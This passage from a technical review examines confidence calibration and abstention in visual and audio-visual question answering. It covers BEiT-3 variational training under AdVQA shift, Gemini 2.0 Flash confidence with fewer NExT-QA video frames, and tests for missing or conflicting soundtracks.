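where p is a distribution chosen before training and λ sets how much the training data count. The second term discourages the method from becoming certain about a weight unless the data justify it.

At test time, the researchers draw 64 networks from q and run each question through all of them. For each question, they average the probabilities and subtract the standard deviation between runs:

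confidence = average probability of the top answer − its standard deviation.

If two answers both average 0.90 across dropout runs but vary by 0.02 and 0.15, their scores are 0.88 and 0.75. Kamath and colleagues had found that this variation was a poor score by itself. In this study, subtracting it from the average raised coverage at 1% risk by about one point for BEiT-3 large, the most accurate of the three models.

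The following results are for BEiT-3 large on ordinary VQA v2 questions. Accuracy is between 78% and 80% in every row.

| Method | Runs per question | C@1% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 32.15% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary training, vector scaling | 1 | 34.52% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary training, Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 34.52% | 1.8% |
| Variational training, mean weights only | 1 | 35.35% | 3.5% |
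| Variational training | 64 | 37.05% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary training, trained selector | 1 | 39.53% | 1.1% |

Variational training improves both coverage and calibration, but a trained selector does better on both and needs only one run. Wieczorek and colleagues claim that variational training gives lower calibration error than vector scaling. Their results support this for ViLT, the smallest model, but not for either version of BEiT-3. Dropout raises coverage by about 2.4 points, almost the same gain as for QA-TIGER.

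#### Coverage as the shift grows

Wieczorek and colleagues then used the same mixtures of VQA v2 and AdVQA as Dancette and colleagues. The table shows coverage at 1% overall risk for BEiT-3 large, first for ordinary training and then for variational training. The same threshold applies to all question types.

| Share from AdVQA | All questions | Yes-or-no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% / 37.3% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 6.5% / 13.2% | 20.0% / 26.7% |
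| 10% | 25.4% / 30.2% | 48.5% / 51.4% | 2.6% / 7.6% | 14.5% / 20.7% |
| 33% | 11.0% / 15.8% | 26.7% / 32.8% | 0.0% / 1.1% | 4.0% / 9.3% |
| 50% | 6.0% / 10.5% | 16.3% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.5% / 5.3% |
| 67% | 2.6% / 6.5% | 7.8% / 17.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 2.8% |

As the share of AdVQA questions grows, accuracy falls equally fast with both kinds of training, but the variational model remains better calibrated. The paper suggests that variational training may be fundamentally more robust, because its relative advantage in coverage grows with the shift. However, the absolute advantage shrinks slightly, from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points, and the relative advantage grows mainly because the ordinary model's coverage approaches zero. The results show only that the benefit persists under the shift.

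AdVQA has more number questions than VQA v2, so mixing the two also changes the proportions of question types. That change accounts for little of the loss of coverage. If each type had kept its original coverage, the ordinary model would have answered about 28% of the questions in the half-and-half mixture, but it answered only 6%.

At 10% AdVQA, the ordinary model answers nearly half the yes-or-no questions but almost none of the number questions. A system could therefore meet its overall error limit by leaving counting questions unanswered. In the audio-visual tests, counting questions have some of the lowest accuracies on rare answers, so audio-visual systems could do the same without overall coverage revealing it.

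#### Why the two baselines differ

On the mixture with 10% AdVQA questions, BEiT-3 large covers 25.4% of questions with ordinary training and no selector. OFA-Large, which is about as accurate on ordinary questions, covers 1.3% with MSP and needs the peer-trained selector to match that 25.4%. So the collapse in coverage that Dancette and colleagues observed does not happen to every accurate model.

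The cause is unclear because the models differ in design, output and training data. Another relevant difference is when training stopped. Wieczorek and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best average coverage at risks of 1% to 5% on validation questions. They found that as training continues, coverage at low risk starts to decline first and accuracy last. A model chosen for accuracy may already have lost some of its ability to rank answers. Retraining QA-TIGER with this stopping rule would be an easy way to test whether the same is true for audio-visual questions.

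### Fewer video frames for a large generative model

Adversarial questions are harder, but the model still receives the whole image. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) kept the questions the same and removed some of the evidence. It tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a dataset about everyday videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with only 6. A third of the questions ask about causes, a third about the order of events, and a third about details visible in a single frame.

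Ortiz measured confidence in two ways. In one set of runs, Gemini produced a number between 0 and 1 with its answer. In another, it produced a single letter from A to E, and he calculated confidence from the probabilities of the five letters. Because the instructions differed, accuracy in the two sets isn't directly comparable.

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when stating confidence | 76.4% | 72.6% |
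| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Accuracy with single-letter replies | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Average probability of the chosen letter | 0.870 | 0.876 |

With two thirds of the frames removed, Gemini's stated confidence fell by 2.8 points on average and its accuracy by 3.8, so its overconfidence grew only from about 7 points to about 8. Ortiz concludes from the small change in confidence that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, but confidence should match accuracy, which also changed little. The median confidence did not change at all, because Gemini mostly used a few round numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.9. Ortiz acknowledges that videos can be repetitive and that fewer frames need not mean proportionally less information.

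Thresholds also worked better than his conclusion suggests. With a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% when frames were removed, while the error rate barely changed (9.4% and 9.3%), which is how a selector should respond to weaker evidence. Ortiz illustrates overconfidence with a question about two dogs that Gemini answered correctly with 18 frames but incorrectly with 6. Its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, so the system would have declined to answer at this threshold.

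The letter probabilities are better evidence for his concern. When Gemini saw six frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell by about five points, from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of its chosen letter fell by one point. With frames from only the second half, accuracy fell by nearly four points and the probability did not fall. Stated confidence seems somewhat more sensitive to missing evidence than the letter probabilities are.

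Descriptive questions may also be a problem. At the 0.71 threshold, Gemini answered 81 of these 100 questions with either number of frames, but its errors rose from 6 to 11. The overall error rate stayed level because the system abstained more often on the other two types, where errors fell from 12 to 4. These counts are too small to establish a difference between question types.

The study covers one older model and one dataset, and its sample is too small to measure coverage at 1% risk. At the strictest threshold it reports, Gemini answered 52 questions and got one wrong, an error rate of 1.9%. Two earlier analyses are consistent with the view that large models judge their own answers imperfectly. Ortiz reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that multimodal models tend to answer instead of admitting uncertainty, and that better prompts reduced the problem without removing it. Wieczorek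 and colleagues cite Xuan and colleagues (2025) for the view that asking such models to state their confidence has mostly been ineffective.

Ortiz proposes training models so that their stated confidence falls when they receive fewer frames or less of the video. This could make a model underconfident when one frame is enough to answer. It would be safer to remove frames at random during training and teach the model to predict whether its answer is still correct, so that its confidence falls only when the missing frames matter.

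### Missing sound, conflicting sound and rare answers

Text questions provide a harder test of whether confidence scores can detect missing information. A later version of SQuAD includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. Kamath and colleagues tried to detect these by treating every question with confidence below a threshold as unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0% and MSP 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. A confidence score that ranks answerable questions fairly well can therefore be little help in detecting unanswerable ones.

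Losing the soundtrack creates this situation for some audio-visual questions, and an answer prior makes the effect on confidence hard to interpret. For example, 90% of the answers in MUSIC-AVQA to the template "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?" are "yes". A calibrated model might be 99% confident on a typical clip with sound. Without sound, it should rely on the prior and answer "yes" with 90% confidence.

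The model's confidence has fallen by only nine points although it has lost all the relevant evidence, and it is now wrong on every question whose answer is "no". Measuring the drop in confidence is therefore not enough to judge how a model responds to missing sound. Evaluations also need to compare confidence with accuracy, and report accuracy separately for common and rare answers.

None of the experiments in this section does that. The mixtures test whether confidence is comparable across sources, and Ortiz's design tests the response to lost frames. AdVQA questions are difficult for many reasons besides rare answers. In NExT-QA, the options differ for each question, so no short list of answers dominates as it does in MUSIC-AVQA. All of the experiments also leave out sound.

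Conflicting evidence calls for a different response. If the soundtrack of a violin video contains a trumpet, the correct answer to the template above is "no", and a model that detects the conflict should be confident. If the question is which instrument is playing, low confidence is appropriate only when the question leaves unclear whether it refers to the sound or the picture. Ra and colleagues showed that models make more errors when sound and picture conflict. Abstention could prevent those errors only if the models had low confidence in their wrong answers.

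Researchers could test this with MUSIC-AVQA, which includes videos with replaced soundtracks, by comparing a model's confidence and accuracy on those clips and on ordinary ones. They could also ask the same questions about each video with its original soundtrack, with silence and with a soundtrack from another performance, to separate the effect of missing sound from that of conflicting sound. They would need to check the reference answers for each version, because a new soundtrack can change the correct answer from "yes" to "no".
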